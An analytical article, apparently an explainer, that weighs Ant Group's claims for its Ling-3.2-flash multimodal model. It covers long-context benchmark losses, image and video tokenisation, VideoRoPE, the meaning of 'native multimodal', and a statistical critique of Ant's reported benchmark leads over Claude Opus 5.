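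But Kimi Linear did much worse in an outside test. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, on tasks that included retrieval, counting, reasoning, question answering and code. Its main score averages performance over all the lengths up to a limit. Kimi Linear scored 42.4 with a limit of 128,000 tokens and 33.1 with a limit of a million, which is 22% lower. The drop at a million tokens itself is probably larger, because the second score still includes the shorter lengths and a third of the formula doesn't change with length.

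RULER's results are consistent with this, because a model can be nearly perfect at spotting an odd sentence and still struggle when the text contains many plausible alternatives. Many of RULER's tasks involve finding planted facts that are easy to recognize, and Huang and colleagues left out its counting tasks because the best models had already mastered them. Their own retrieval test hides eight related passages in a long conversation, and the model has to work out which one the question refers to.

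A loss of 22% is also fairly typical. The 26 models lost an average of 24.3%, with individual losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without extended reasoning. Part of the average loss comes from missing input, because the testers cut out the middle of the text for models with windows shorter than a million tokens.

Hybrid designs had mixed results. Among the 11 models that ran without extended reasoning, the hybrids Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi Linear had the smallest losses, at 19.8% and 22%, but Qwen3-Next, another hybrid, lost 35%. The type of attention evidently doesn't determine how well a model handles long inputs.

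Retrieval, which Ant's claim is about, was one of the two abilities that declined most. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the limit rose from 128,000 to a million tokens, while its score for learning from examples in the input stayed at 98. Code understanding declined less in many models.

Other studies found similar losses with different tasks. In *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of analysis across large collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million. MiniMax-M1 scored 11.6 at a million. It is a hybrid model that uses Lightning Attention, the linear attention that Ant replaced with KDA.

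Accuracy can drop well before the input reaches a million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and reports a median drop in accuracy of 10.4 percentage points. Much of the drop came from models making up answers about things that weren't in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of such answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. One model lost no accuracy over that range.

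Accuracy also depends on where the relevant information appears in the input. In *General Decision Models* (2026), all three models tested for this, including the recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle, even though the inputs were at most 16,000 tokens long.

None of these studies tested a Ling model, and all used text, so they can't show how Ling-3.2-flash handles an hour of video. But they make Ant's claim hard to accept in its general form. The claim may well be true for finding a distinctive fact in a long document. A noticeable loss is more likely for a task such as comparing hundreds of similar contracts, and it is up to Ant to show otherwise.

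Models can also do many long tasks without a long window. Belcak and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol work with short contexts, usually of 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, by regularly replacing the task history with a summary. They found little or no loss of accuracy across a wide range of tasks, including software repairs and questions about long documents. Ant used a similar method when it tested Ling-3.0-flash as a single agent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Each time the history reached 64,000 tokens, the system replaced it with a summary and continued.

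## How does it read images and video?

Ant's guide doesn't describe the parts of Ling-3.2-flash that process images, so the account below follows an image through its smaller relative, Ling-3.0-flash-VL.

### From pixels to tokens

Ling-3.0-flash-VL has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors. It has 27 layers and 0.4 billion parameters, according to SGLang's guide. A screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels would go through these steps:

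1. The software trims or rescales the image slightly so that it divides evenly, here to 1280 by 704, and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. That gives 80 × 44 = 3,520 patches. Each has 256 pixels with three colour values, so 768 numbers.
2. The encoder converts each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through its layers. It is a vision transformer, a design in which every patch can normally draw on every other patch. The vector for part of a letter can then also carry information about the word around it.
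3. The model merges each block of two by two patches into one, which leaves 40 × 22 = 880 vectors.
4. The projector, a small network of two layers, converts each of these into a vector the language model can read.
5. The 880 vectors take their places among the text tokens, and all of them go through the same 42 layers, with the same routers and experts.

The projector is necessary because the encoder's vectors don't follow the pattern that the language model uses for words. In its simplest form it calculates

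h = W₂ f(W₁ z)

where z is the merged vector from the encoder, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned numbers, and f is a simple function that lets the network do more than rescale its input. Training adjusts the tables until the results are useful to the language model.

Ling-3.0-flash-VL activates 0.4 billion more parameters than its text parent, which matches the size of the encoder. Text tokens don't pass through the encoder, so a request without images should need about as much arithmetic as it would in the text parent.

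### Images of any size

Many encoders accept only one image size. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained their test models on 224-by-224-pixel images, then doubled the width and height for the last stage because reading text and charts requires fine detail. Shrinking an A4 page to a height of 224 pixels leaves ten-point type less than three pixels high, which is too small to read.

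Ling-3.0-flash-VL has what Ant Group calls an "arbitrary-resolution visual encoder". The number of patches depends on the image's size and shape, so a long receipt doesn't have to be squeezed into a square. The standard settings allow up to 4,194,304 pixels per image (2,048 by 2,048 for a square), and an image of that size uses about 4,100 tokens. The software first shrinks larger images, so they lose detail.

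### What a page and a video cost

After merging, each token covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. For video, the model also combines frames in pairs, which halves the number of tokens. The cost of a video is therefore roughly:

tokens ≈ (seconds × frames per second / 2) × (width / 32) × (height / 32)

The table applies these rules to some common inputs. It is an illustration, because Ling-3.2-flash may use other patch sizes, and it assumes the software doesn't shrink the video frames.

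| Input | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch | 39 × 55 blocks | 2,145 |
| A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch | shrunk to the size limit | about 4,100 |
| Ten-minute video, 1280 × 720, 2 frames per second | 600 pairs × 880 | 528,000 |
| The same video at 1 frame per second | 300 pairs × 880 | 264,000 |
| The same video at 640 × 360, 2 frames per second | 600 pairs × 220 | 132,000 |

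A 500-word page takes about 670 tokens as plain text. The scan that uses fewer tokens needs roughly three times as many, but it also includes the layout, stamps, handwriting and diagrams.

Ten minutes of sharp video would fill about half of Ling-3.2-flash's million-token window, but would need twice the 256,000 tokens that Ling-3.0-flash-VL can hold. An hour at the same settings would need 3.2 million tokens, too many for either model, so users would have to use smaller frames or fewer of them.

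Ant's API doesn't currently allow long video analysis, although Ant presents it as a benefit of the million-token window. *Multimodal Understanding*, Ant Group's guide to both models, limits each request to one video of at most 30 seconds. The service takes two frames per second, up to a maximum of 32. At 1280 by 720, 32 frames would use about 14,000 tokens, or 1.4% of the window. A 30-second clip has 60 frames at that rate, and the guide doesn't explain whether the service spreads the 32 frames over the clip or stops after 16 seconds.

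Developers could send frames as separate images instead, but a request can include only 40, or one frame every 15 seconds for a ten-minute video. Forty scanned pages at 150 dots per inch would use about 86,000 tokens, so images alone can't come close to filling the million-token window unless Ling-3.2-flash uses far more tokens per image than this estimate assumes.

### How the model keeps track of place and time

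A model also needs the position of each patch. Full attention encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers, a method known as rotary position codes. A text token needs only one position, but a patch of video needs a time, a column and a row.

The simplest approach is to number all the patches in one long line. In a frame 40 patches wide and 22 high, the patch directly below another is then 40 positions away, and the patch in the same spot in the next frame is 880 positions away, so the codes no longer show that these patches are neighbours.

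M-RoPE, from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL model, gives each patch three positions and divides the rotating numbers among them. Of 128 numbers, the first 32 encode time, the next 48 the column and the last 48 the row. The first numbers rotate fastest. With a common frequency base of one million, the 16 pairs that encode time complete a full turn every 6 to 160 steps, so frames far apart in a long video can have nearly the same time code.

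Ling-3.0-flash-VL uses VideoRoPE, a scheme designed to fix this (Wei, Liu and colleagues, *VideoRoPE*, 2025). It keeps the split of 32, 48 and 48 but gives time the slowest pairs. At the same setting, these take between 200,000 and 5 million steps to complete a full turn, so the time code doesn't repeat within any ordinary video. Columns and rows alternate among the faster pairs, which suits them because a frame is only a few dozen patches wide.

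VideoRoPE also changes how the positions are numbered. For a patch in column w and row h of frame k, they are:

- time: T + δk
- column: T + δk + w − W/2
- row: T + δk + h − H/2

T is the number of text tokens before the video, W and H are the width and height of the frame in patches, and δ sets the spacing between successive frames. Suppose 100 text tokens come first and δ is 2. In a frame of 40 by 22 patches, the patch in column 30 and row 5 of frame 5 gets the positions (110, 120, 104). The centre of that frame is at (110, 110, 110). Text tokens also have three equal positions, so they lie on the same line as the frame centres. M-RoPE starts each frame from a corner, which puts the text after a video closer to one corner of the picture than to the others.

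Wei and colleagues compared the schemes by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model with each one on about 1.3 million question-and-answer pairs about short videos. In one test, the model has to answer a question about a single image hidden in a long video. A harder version adds similar images as distractors. The team also used LongVideoBench and MLVU, two sets of questions about long videos, with up to 64,000 tokens of input, eight times the training length. TAD-RoPE in the table is another one-line scheme, with different step sizes for text and images.

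| Scheme | Hidden image | Hidden image with distractors | LongVideoBench (64,000 tokens) | MLVU (64,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long line | 31.8 | 30.2 | 54.0 | 62.0 |
| TAD-RoPE | 29.3 | 29.6 | 53.4 | 60.7 |
| M-RoPE | 78.7 | 74.7 | 54.4 | 61.1 |
| VideoRoPE | 91.1 | 87.1 | 57.3 | 65.6 |

VideoRoPE did best throughout, although its lead on ordinary questions was only about three or four points. On a test of false claims about the order of events, it scored 58.5 and M-RoPE scored 29.0. Both schemes lost exactly four points when distractors appeared, so the results don't fully support the team's explanation that repeating time codes make M-RoPE easily misled by distractors. VideoRoPE was better at finding the image with or without them.

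Alibaba's own developers found a similar fault in M-RoPE. The Qwen3-VL technical report, reprinted in 52nlp's *Qwen3 VL技术报告英中对照版* (2025), attributes weaker understanding of long videos to the division into blocks. Qwen3-VL spreads time, height and width evenly over fast and slow pairs instead of reserving the slow ones for time.

VideoRoPE may matter less in a Ling model than in that experiment. The test model used full attention in every layer, but most layers in Ling-3.0-flash-VL are KDA layers, which have no rotary codes in Moonshot's design. Those layers would have to get position information from the order of the patches and from what the encoder put into each vector.

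### Is it "native multimodal"?

Ant Group describes both Ling-3.0-flash-VL and Ling-3.2-flash as native multimodal models that work "without relying on external vision modules". Taken literally, this seems to conflict with Ling-3.0-flash-VL's 27-layer encoder. The claim makes sense if "external" means a separate model that describes pictures in words, since Ling-3.0-flash-VL's language model receives the encoder's vectors directly. Because Ant uses the same phrase for a model that has an encoder, the phrase isn't evidence that Ling-3.2-flash lacks one.

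Developers use "native" in at least three ways:

- **No separate encoder.** Patches go almost directly into the same network as words. In their survey of the field, An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, call this early fusion and regard it as the fullest form of native design.
- **Joint training from the start.** The model may have an encoder, but it sees text and images together from the first step. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use "early fusion" in this sense, so even the technical term is ambiguous.
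- **Joint training at some later point.** On its Kimi website, Moonshot calls Kimi K2.5 native although it built the model from Kimi K2, a text model, by training it further on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens.

An and colleagues also count models with encoders as native if the language model trains on the combined input. They exclude designs that attach an encoder to a finished, frozen language model. Kimi K2.5 qualifies, and Ling-3.0-flash-VL probably does too, since Ant says it used joint training. But inclusionAI says it built the model on Ling-3.0-flash, which suggests that vision came after much of the text training. That would make the model native only in the loosest of the three senses. The same would be true of Ling-3.2-flash if Ant built it from Ling-3.1-flash.

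Models with an encoder answered questions about images better than models without one in experiments by Brown and colleagues, especially when the questions involved text and charts. The researchers trained the models from scratch with language backbones of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, giving each design the same total computing budget. Making the language model larger by the size of the missing encoder didn't close the gap. An encoder trained together with the language model did as well as one trained beforehand. An earlier study by Shukor and colleagues (2025) had found no disadvantage without an encoder. Brown and colleagues think that study's encoder may have learned too slowly, and that its combined measure of text and image performance hid the difference.

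### Is it better to add vision early?

The argument for training on text and images together from early on is that a model trained first on text alone has already learned to answer without using images. When images are added later, it may answer from what pictures usually show instead of what the given picture shows.

In its *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot tested when to add visual tokens during training. It compared three versions that received the same number of these tokens, either spread thinly throughout training or concentrated near the end.

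| Vision begins | Share of visual tokens from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Introducing vision early was best on five of the six measures and nearly tied on the sixth. The largest gain was 4.8 points, in visual reasoning. Brown and colleagues also found that delaying vision lowered scores on visual questions when the number of image examples stayed the same.

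To look for the cause inside the model, researchers at Meta gave five models the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after between zero and 800 billion tokens of text alone (*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, 2026). The more text a model had trained on first, the less attention it paid to image tokens, which the researchers call "vision laziness". Their performance test is less clear. Visual scores fell steeply when visual training started late, but the total budget was fixed at a trillion tokens, so the model that started last also saw only a fifth as much visual data as the one that started first.

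Liew and colleagues found the benefits and drawbacks of adding vision late to be more evenly balanced. They trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 56 billion tokens, always with the same amounts of text and captioned images. Adding vision late made the models better at predicting captions but worse at predicting text. The improvement in captions was 40% smaller in the larger model, and it didn't consistently lead to better answers to visual questions. The team therefore recommends adding vision early, particularly for large models.

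On balance, the research favours introducing vision early in training, but it doesn't show that a late start ruins a model. Most of these experiments used models with a few billion parameters at most, and Moonshot's own K2.5 started from a text model. Ling-3.2-flash could still process images well after a late start, especially if the later joint training was long, but Ant hasn't published how long it was.

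### Did adding vision improve the text model?

inclusionAI reports that Ling-3.0-flash-VL scored 42 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score from an independent tester, compared with 38 for Ling-3.0-flash. According to 杨, Ant credits joint multimodal training with improving the model's text abilities.

The comparison uses the same version of the index, which rules out one common source of error. It doesn't isolate the effect of vision, because Ant may have changed several other things between the two releases:

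- The newer model may have trained on more text or better text.
- Its final training may have improved. Ant says it introduced a cycle of acting and checking the result by sight, and practice at correcting mistakes could also help with agent tasks that involve no images.
- It may reason for longer before answering, which often raises scores at a higher cost.
- The index may have included images. Artificial Analysis's page on the model lists a visual reasoning test among its evaluations. If version 4.1.1 counted that test, part of the gain would have nothing to do with text.

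Other research shows that Ant's explanation is possible. In *See the Text* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on instructions shown as pictures of text. It improved more on five ordinary text benchmarks than a version fine-tuned on similar material in plain text. But pictures of text are an unusual kind of visual data, and most of Ant's images were presumably different.

The Meta team found the opposite for ordinary images. When they kept the amount of text fixed and added captioned pictures, language scores fell slightly. Training with plain backgrounds or even random noise made the model better at predicting text, while natural photographs made it slightly worse. So even a real gain in text performance wouldn't prove that the model had learned something useful about the world from pictures. The study also found that text and images conflicted less when each had its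 own feed-forward parameters. An MoE model could achieve something similar if its router learned to send image tokens and text tokens to different experts.

Vision is only one possible reason for the newer model's four-point lead on the index. A fair test would be to continue training Ling-3.0-flash twice, once with images and once without, keeping the text, computing budget and final stage the same. Ant hasn't published such a comparison.

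## Do Ant's published scores show that it beats Claude Opus 5?

Ling-3.2-flash scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on all three tests that 杨 reported at the launch. These results are some evidence that it can compete with Opus 5 on visual tasks, but they don't show that it is the better model. One of the leads could easily be due to chance, and the other two depend heavily on how testers run and score the models.

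Claude Opus 5 comes from the American company Anthropic. Customers can choose how much effort it puts into an answer, and Ant's comparison uses the highest setting, "max". All scores below are out of 100.

| Test | Task | Ling-3.2-flash | Claude Opus 5 (max) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | turn pictures of pages into structured text | 92.21 | 90.56 | 1.65 |
| ZEROBench (subquestions) | answer hard questions about images | 43.71 | 39.52 | 4.19 |
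| Vision2Web | build websites from pictures of them | 85.86 | 80.20 | 5.66 |

Yang's report lists no test on which Ling-3.2-flash trails Opus 5. It also doesn't identify who ran Opus 5 or what software and instructions they used.

### OmniDocBench: copying out a page

In OmniDocBench, the model gets an image of a page and must write out everything on it in the right reading order, with tables and formulas in standard code formats. To build it, Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (*OmniDocBench*, 2024) started from more than 200,000 PDF documents, picked 6,000 different-looking pages, and narrowed them down to 981. The pages cover nine kinds of document, including academic papers, exam papers, newspapers and handwritten notes. Software drafted the reference answers and people corrected them. The version Ant used has 1,355 pages, after the developers added 374 to balance Chinese and English and include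 more formulas, according to *MinerU2.5* (2025).

A typical item might be a page from a financial report with two columns of text and a table. The scoring software separates the model's answer into text, tables and formulas, matches each piece to the reference, and calculates:

overall = [(1 − text error) × 100 + table score + formula score] / 3

Text error is the share of characters that would have to change to turn the model's answer into the reference. If a model reads "Revenue rose 12%" as "Revenue rose 17%", one of 16 characters is wrong, so the error is about 0.06. One wrong letter in a word would count the same, although the wrong figure could do far more harm. The table score compares the structure of a table and the contents of its cells, and the formula score compares the characters that appear when software displays the formula. A model with an average text error of 0.06, a table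 score of 90 and a formula score of 92 would get 92 overall, close to Ling-3.2-flash's result.

The three parts count equally, although the original version had 15,979 text paragraphs and only 428 tables. Ling-3.2-flash's 1.65-point lead could therefore come entirely from tables, if it scored about five points higher on them and the same on the other two parts.

Version 1.5 also has a known flaw in how it matches answers to references. In an example from *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), the reference treats a multi-line formula as one block, and a model that writes the same formula as separate blocks can drop from nearly full marks to nearly zero. Version 1.6 fixes this by trying different ways of splitting and merging the model's answer, and Google's Gemini 3 models gained substantially from the change. Either Ling-3.2-flash or Opus 5 could have lost points on version 1.5 for correct answers that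 were split differently from the reference.

In *RankShift*, Afolabi and Lee (2026) studied how much such choices affect model rankings. They scored 16 models on the text in these 1,355 pages, changing one part of the method at a time. They measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column converts τ into the approximate share of model pairs that swap places.

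| What changed | Average τ | Pairs that swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the reference answers (when matched piece by piece) | 0.33 | a third |
| Type of document | 0.48 | a quarter |
| Page layout | 0.49 | a quarter |
| Formula for text similarity | 0.78 | a ninth |
| Scanned pages instead of digital ones | 0.80 | a tenth |

The 16 models included neither Ling-3.2-flash nor Opus 5, and estimates from so few models are rough. But a lead as small as 1.65 points could easily reverse with another reference format or a different mix of pages.

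The language of the documents could also matter. In the original tests by Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a text error of 0.144 on English pages and 0.409 on Chinese ones, while Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B had 0.096 and 0.218. Those models are old, and Opus 5 may read Chinese very well. Still, a Chinese developer's model could have a better average score without being better on English documents, and Ant's single figure doesn't show whether that is the case here.

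The best models also have little room left to improve on these pages. With the corrected matching of version 1.6, *MinerU2.5-Pro* reports scores between 95.72 and 96.19 for three specialist models with 0.9 to 1.2 billion parameters. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 96.58 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters on the full version 1.6, which adds 296 harder pages. Ling-3.2-flash's 92.21 isn't exactly comparable, because the matching was different. But models hundreds of times smaller seem to do this job at least as well, though they can't do most of the other things that Ling-3.2-flash or Opus 5 can.

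Targeted training explains much of the specialists' success. The MinerU team raised its model's score on the 1,355 pages from 93.23 to 96.12 without changing the architecture. It chose the mix of training tasks partly by their weight in OmniDocBench's overall score, and in the last stage it rewarded the model using the benchmark's own metrics. That 2.89-point gain is larger than Ling-3.2-flash's lead over Opus 5. There is no evidence that Ant trained for the test in this way, but a small lead could reflect more training on documents rather than better general vision.

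### ZEROBench: could the lead be chance?

ZEROBench has 100 questions about images, written to be so hard that the leading models of the time could not answer any of them. The questions break down into 334 easier subquestions, and Ant's scores are for the subquestions. As an invented example, a main question might show a crowded shelf and ask for the total weight of the jars with blue lids. Its subquestions could ask how many lids are blue and what weight is printed on a particular jar. Each subquestion has a short answer that is either right or wrong.

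On 334 subquestions, scores of 43.71% and 39.52% correspond to 146 and 132 correct answers, so Ling-3.2-flash answered 14 more correctly. Both scores match whole numbers of answers, which suggests that each model took the test once, since an average over several runs usually wouldn't.

To see whether 14 answers is a large difference, we can treat each test as a random sample of the questions someone might have asked. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from sample to sample, is:

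√(0.437 × 0.563 / 334 + 0.395 × 0.605 / 334) ≈ 0.038

The standard error of the difference is 3.8 percentage points, so Ling-3.2-flash's 4.2-point lead is about 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 27% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.3-point lead for Opus 5 to an 11.7-point lead for Ling-3.2-flash.

This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. In fact they answered the same ones, and a paired comparison can use that. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. If Ling-3.2-flash alone was right on b questions and Opus 5 alone was right on c, the lead in standard errors is:

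z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

We know that b − c is 14, but not b or c. The table shows some of the possibilities.

| Only Ling-3.2-flash right | Only Opus 5 right | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 74 | 1.1 |
| 57 | 43 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 5 | 2.9 |

The top row shows roughly how many disagreements we would expect if the models' successes were unrelated. Models tend to fail the same questions, so the real number is probably lower and the evidence for a real lead is probably somewhat stronger. The lead would reach two standard errors, the usual threshold, only if the models disagreed on at most about 50 of the 334 questions. Ant could show whether it does by publishing both models' answers.

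Ant's lead may also be less certain because the questions are grouped. Each main question has about three subquestions, and a model that misreads an image may get several of them wrong together. The 334 answers would then carry less information than 334 unrelated ones. If the correlation within each group were 0.3, for example, the standard error would be about 30% larger and the unpaired lead would shrink to 0.8 standard errors.

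### Vision2Web: building a website from pictures

*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on longer tasks. In each of its 193 tasks, which span three levels of difficulty, a model works as an agent to rebuild a website from images of its pages. The last column gives the average scores of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall in the paper's tests, which predate Opus 5.

| Level | Tasks | What the model receives | What it must build | Claude Opus 4.5 |
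|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static webpage | 100 | 3 images of one page, as seen on a computer, tablet and phone | a page that adapts to each screen | 53.4 |
| Interactive frontend | 66 | about 6 images and a short description | several linked pages with working menus | 56.6 |
| Full-stack website | 27 | about 8 images and a list of requirements | a complete site that stores data and has user accounts | 48.0 |

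One full-stack task is to build a forum modelled on Airbnb's community site. An AI agent tests the finished site in a browser by following a script. It logs in with a phone number, starts a new post, fills in the title and topic, and presses "Submit" without writing any text. The site should reject the post and show an error message. The agent then adds the text and submits again, and the site should open the new post with the right title and content. The functional score is the share of such checks that the site passes.

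A second AI model grades the appearance by dividing each page into blocks, such as a menu or a row of pictures, and comparing them with the original design. Each block scores 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A block shifted by less than two pixels scores 0.75, and a missing block scores 0.

He and colleagues compared both graders with people. The agent's verdict was correct on 218 of 250 checks, or 87%. For appearance, the AI grader's rankings of pages had an average correlation of 0.66 with people's rankings, compared with 0.78 between two people. Replacing the AI grader with other models changed the scores but not the order of the four systems tested. The test is therefore reasonably good at ranking models under identical conditions, but scores from different graders aren't directly comparable.

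Scores depend even more on the program that lets the model read files, write code and run commands. The researchers tried two, Claude Code and OpenHands. GPT-5 averaged 16.5 on full-stack tasks with Claude Code and 34.1 with OpenHands. Gemini 3 Pro's score on interactive sites rose from 14.0 to 35.2 with the same switch. Claude Opus 4.5's full-stack average rose less, from 43.7 to 48.0. These differences make Ling-3.2-flash's 5.66-point lead hard to interpret unless both models used the same program, or each used the one that suits it best.

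It also isn't clear which tasks Ant's score covers. In the original Vision2Web study, He and colleagues report each level separately and give no overall score, while Ant gives a single number. Other developers have used only part of the test. *WebCoder* (2026) ran only the 66 interactive tasks, allowed two hours for each, and graded appearance with a different model from the one He and colleagues used. Someone could reasonably call a result from either set-up a "Vision2Web score".

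How much of the lead could be due to chance also depends on the number of tasks. If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points (a guess for illustration), a lead of 5.66 points would be about 2.2 standard errors with all 193 tasks, 1.3 with the 66 interactive tasks, and 0.8 with the 27 full-stack tasks. If Ant used the whole test under equal conditions, this would probably be the most convincing of its three results.

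### A much smaller Ling model also matches Opus 5

Ling-3.2-air activates only 5.5 billion parameters per token but scored 80.73 on Vision2Web. That is about half a point above the score Ant had reported for Opus 5 less than three weeks earlier, and only five points below the much larger Ling-3.2-flash.

Its predecessor of the same size, Ling-3.0-flash-VL, had scored 57.69. IT之家 reports large gains on other tests as well:

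| Test | What it measures | Ling-3.0-flash-VL | Ling-3.2-air | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | very hard academic questions | 21.96 | 31.42 | 9.46 |
| SWE-bench Pro | fixing problems in real software projects | 26.40 | 58.28 | 31.88 |
| AutomationBench-AA | completing multistep workflows | 15.7% | 61% | 45.3 |
| SkillsBench | agent tasks | 42.91 | 67.82 | 24.91 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | professional knowledge work (Elo rating) | 987 | 1340 | 353 |
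| BabyVision | visual understanding | 51.80 | 66.49 | 14.69 |
| MathVision | mathematics with images | 84.31 | 95.66 | 11.35 |
| GDP.pdf | professional document tasks passed in full | 8.4% | 16% | 7.6 |
| Vision2Web | building websites from images | 57.69 | 80.73 | 23.04 |

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 353-point lead means that the newer model would win about 88% of them. The GDP.pdf score nearly doubled, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Ling-3.2-air still fails to fully complete 84% of the tasks.

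Real progress is the most natural explanation for gains on nine different tests. Preparing for one benchmark would be hard to turn into gains on all of them, and SWE-bench Pro, where the score more than doubled, tests fixing code rather than copying a design. The model's size didn't change, so the improvement must have come mostly from training. But Ant selected these tests too, and a list of improvements leaves out any scores that stayed the same or fell.

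The pattern also fits training aimed at this kind of work. According to TechNode, Ant focused Ling-3.2-air on agents that use tools and complete professional workflows. Most of the largest gains are on agent tasks, while academic questions and visual understanding improved less. 杨 reported that even Ling-3.0-flash-VL could correct a web page's code after comparing the result with the original image, which is close to what Vision2Web tests. Such training is legitimate and benefits customers who want web pages, but it makes a high Vision2Web score weak evidence of ability in other areas.

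Different test conditions could account for part of the result. Ant published the Opus 5 score on November 5 and the Ling-3.2-air score on November 24, and may have changed the software, the time limit or the grader in between. He and colleagues plan to replace both AI graders every quarter. The same problem could affect the 23-point gain over Ling-3.0-flash-VL if Ant reused an old score for that model.

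The most likely explanation is that the model improved greatly at a skill Ant trained it for, with some unknown effect from the test conditions. This doesn't show that a model with 5.5 billion activated parameters equals Opus 5 in general. If a model this small can match Opus 5 on Vision2Web, the test evidently doesn't separate models by overall ability, so Ling-3.2-flash's higher score there is weaker evidence that it beats Opus 5 overall.

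### Were these the right tests and the right rival?

Ant can reasonably defend its choice of tests. The three tests, all created by outside researchers, cover reading, reasoning about images and acting on them, which fits Ant's emphasis on visual understanding and agent tasks. OmniDocBench is among the most widely used tests of its kind, so buyers can compare the result with many other models. Ant recommends Ling-3.1-flash for long software projects, so it would be odd to judge Ling-3.2-flash mainly on that work. Ant also set Opus 5 to maximum effort, whereas developers often compare a new model with a rival on a weaker setting.

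However, a developer usually runs many tests and can choose which ones to publicize. Suppose two models were equally good and each of ten tests favoured one or the other by chance. Either developer would have at least three wins to report about 95% of the time. Nobody outside Ant knows how many comparisons with Opus 5 it made, so three wins are weaker evidence than they would be if Ant had named the tests in advance. The three scores also don't cover 3D work or medical images, which Ant stresses too, and they don't measure cost, speed or how often the models make things up.

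Opus 5 wasn't Anthropic's newest or strongest model either. When it came out on July 24, Anthropic described it as close to, but not equal to, its more expensive Claude Fable 5 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, followed on September 22, just over six weeks before Ling-3.2-flash. Anthropic calls it a major step up from Opus 5 and says it costs 40% less to run (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

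None of the three reported comparisons includes Opus 5.5, which was the alternative to Ling-3.2-flash for a customer choosing a model in November. Ant may have planned its tests before Opus 5.5 appeared, and running an expensive model at maximum effort on hundreds of tasks takes time and money. A modest improvement over Opus 5 would erase Ling-3.2-flash's leads. On ZEROBench, Opus 5.5 would tie Ling-3.2-flash by answering 14 more subquestions correctly than Opus 5 did.

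## What is known about its agent, 3D and medical abilities?

Of these three abilities, Ant's launch scores cover only agent work, through Vision2Web. For 3D scenes and medicine, the evidence comes from related models.

| Ability | Launch score for Ling-3.2-flash | Closest evidence from a sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Long multimodal agent tasks | Vision2Web | Ling-3.0-flash-VL's rating for turning pictures into web pages, and Ling-3.2-air's score for office workflows |
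| 3D understanding and interaction | none | Ling-3.1-flash's rank for designing 3D scenes from written requests |
| Medical images and reports | none | scores of a medical text model built on Ling-3.1-flash |

### Agents that check their work by looking at it

Ant's guide doesn't explain how Ling-3.2-flash keeps to its goal over a long task. For Ling-3.0-flash-VL, Ant describes a repeating cycle of observing, acting, verifying and correcting. It names three uses for the cycle: writing code for web pages, operating programs through their screens, and interpreting medical reports.

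Suppose a user supplies a screenshot of an online shop and asks for code that reproduces it. One round could go like this:

1. **Observe.** The model reads the screenshot and finds a menu, a heading and a row of three product cards. The row is 1,200 pixels wide.
2. **Act.** It writes the code for the page, making each card 400 pixels wide with gaps of 24 pixels between them.
3. **Verify.** A browser displays the page, and the surrounding software sends a picture of it back to the model. The model compares the two pictures and notices that the third card has dropped to a second row.
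4. **Correct.** Three cards and two gaps need 3 × 400 + 2 × 24 = 1,248 pixels, which is 48 too many. The model narrows each card to 384 pixels, and the row now fits exactly.

The browser then displays the new version, and the cycle repeats until the pictures match or the agent runs out of time or attempts. This lets the model work from the actual result instead of predicting how the browser will lay out the page, as it would have to if it wrote the page in one go.

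LingSante-3.1-air-VL, a medical model built on Ling-3.0-flash-VL, needs an external environment to work as an agent, according to inclusionAI. The environment provides tools, tracks the current state and validates actions, so an agent's success depends partly on software outside the model.

A visual check can also miss errors. A "Buy" button that does nothing looks the same as one that works, so the agent has to click it to find out. The model usually checks its own work, so if it misread a price in the original screenshot, it may overlook the mistake when it compares the pictures.

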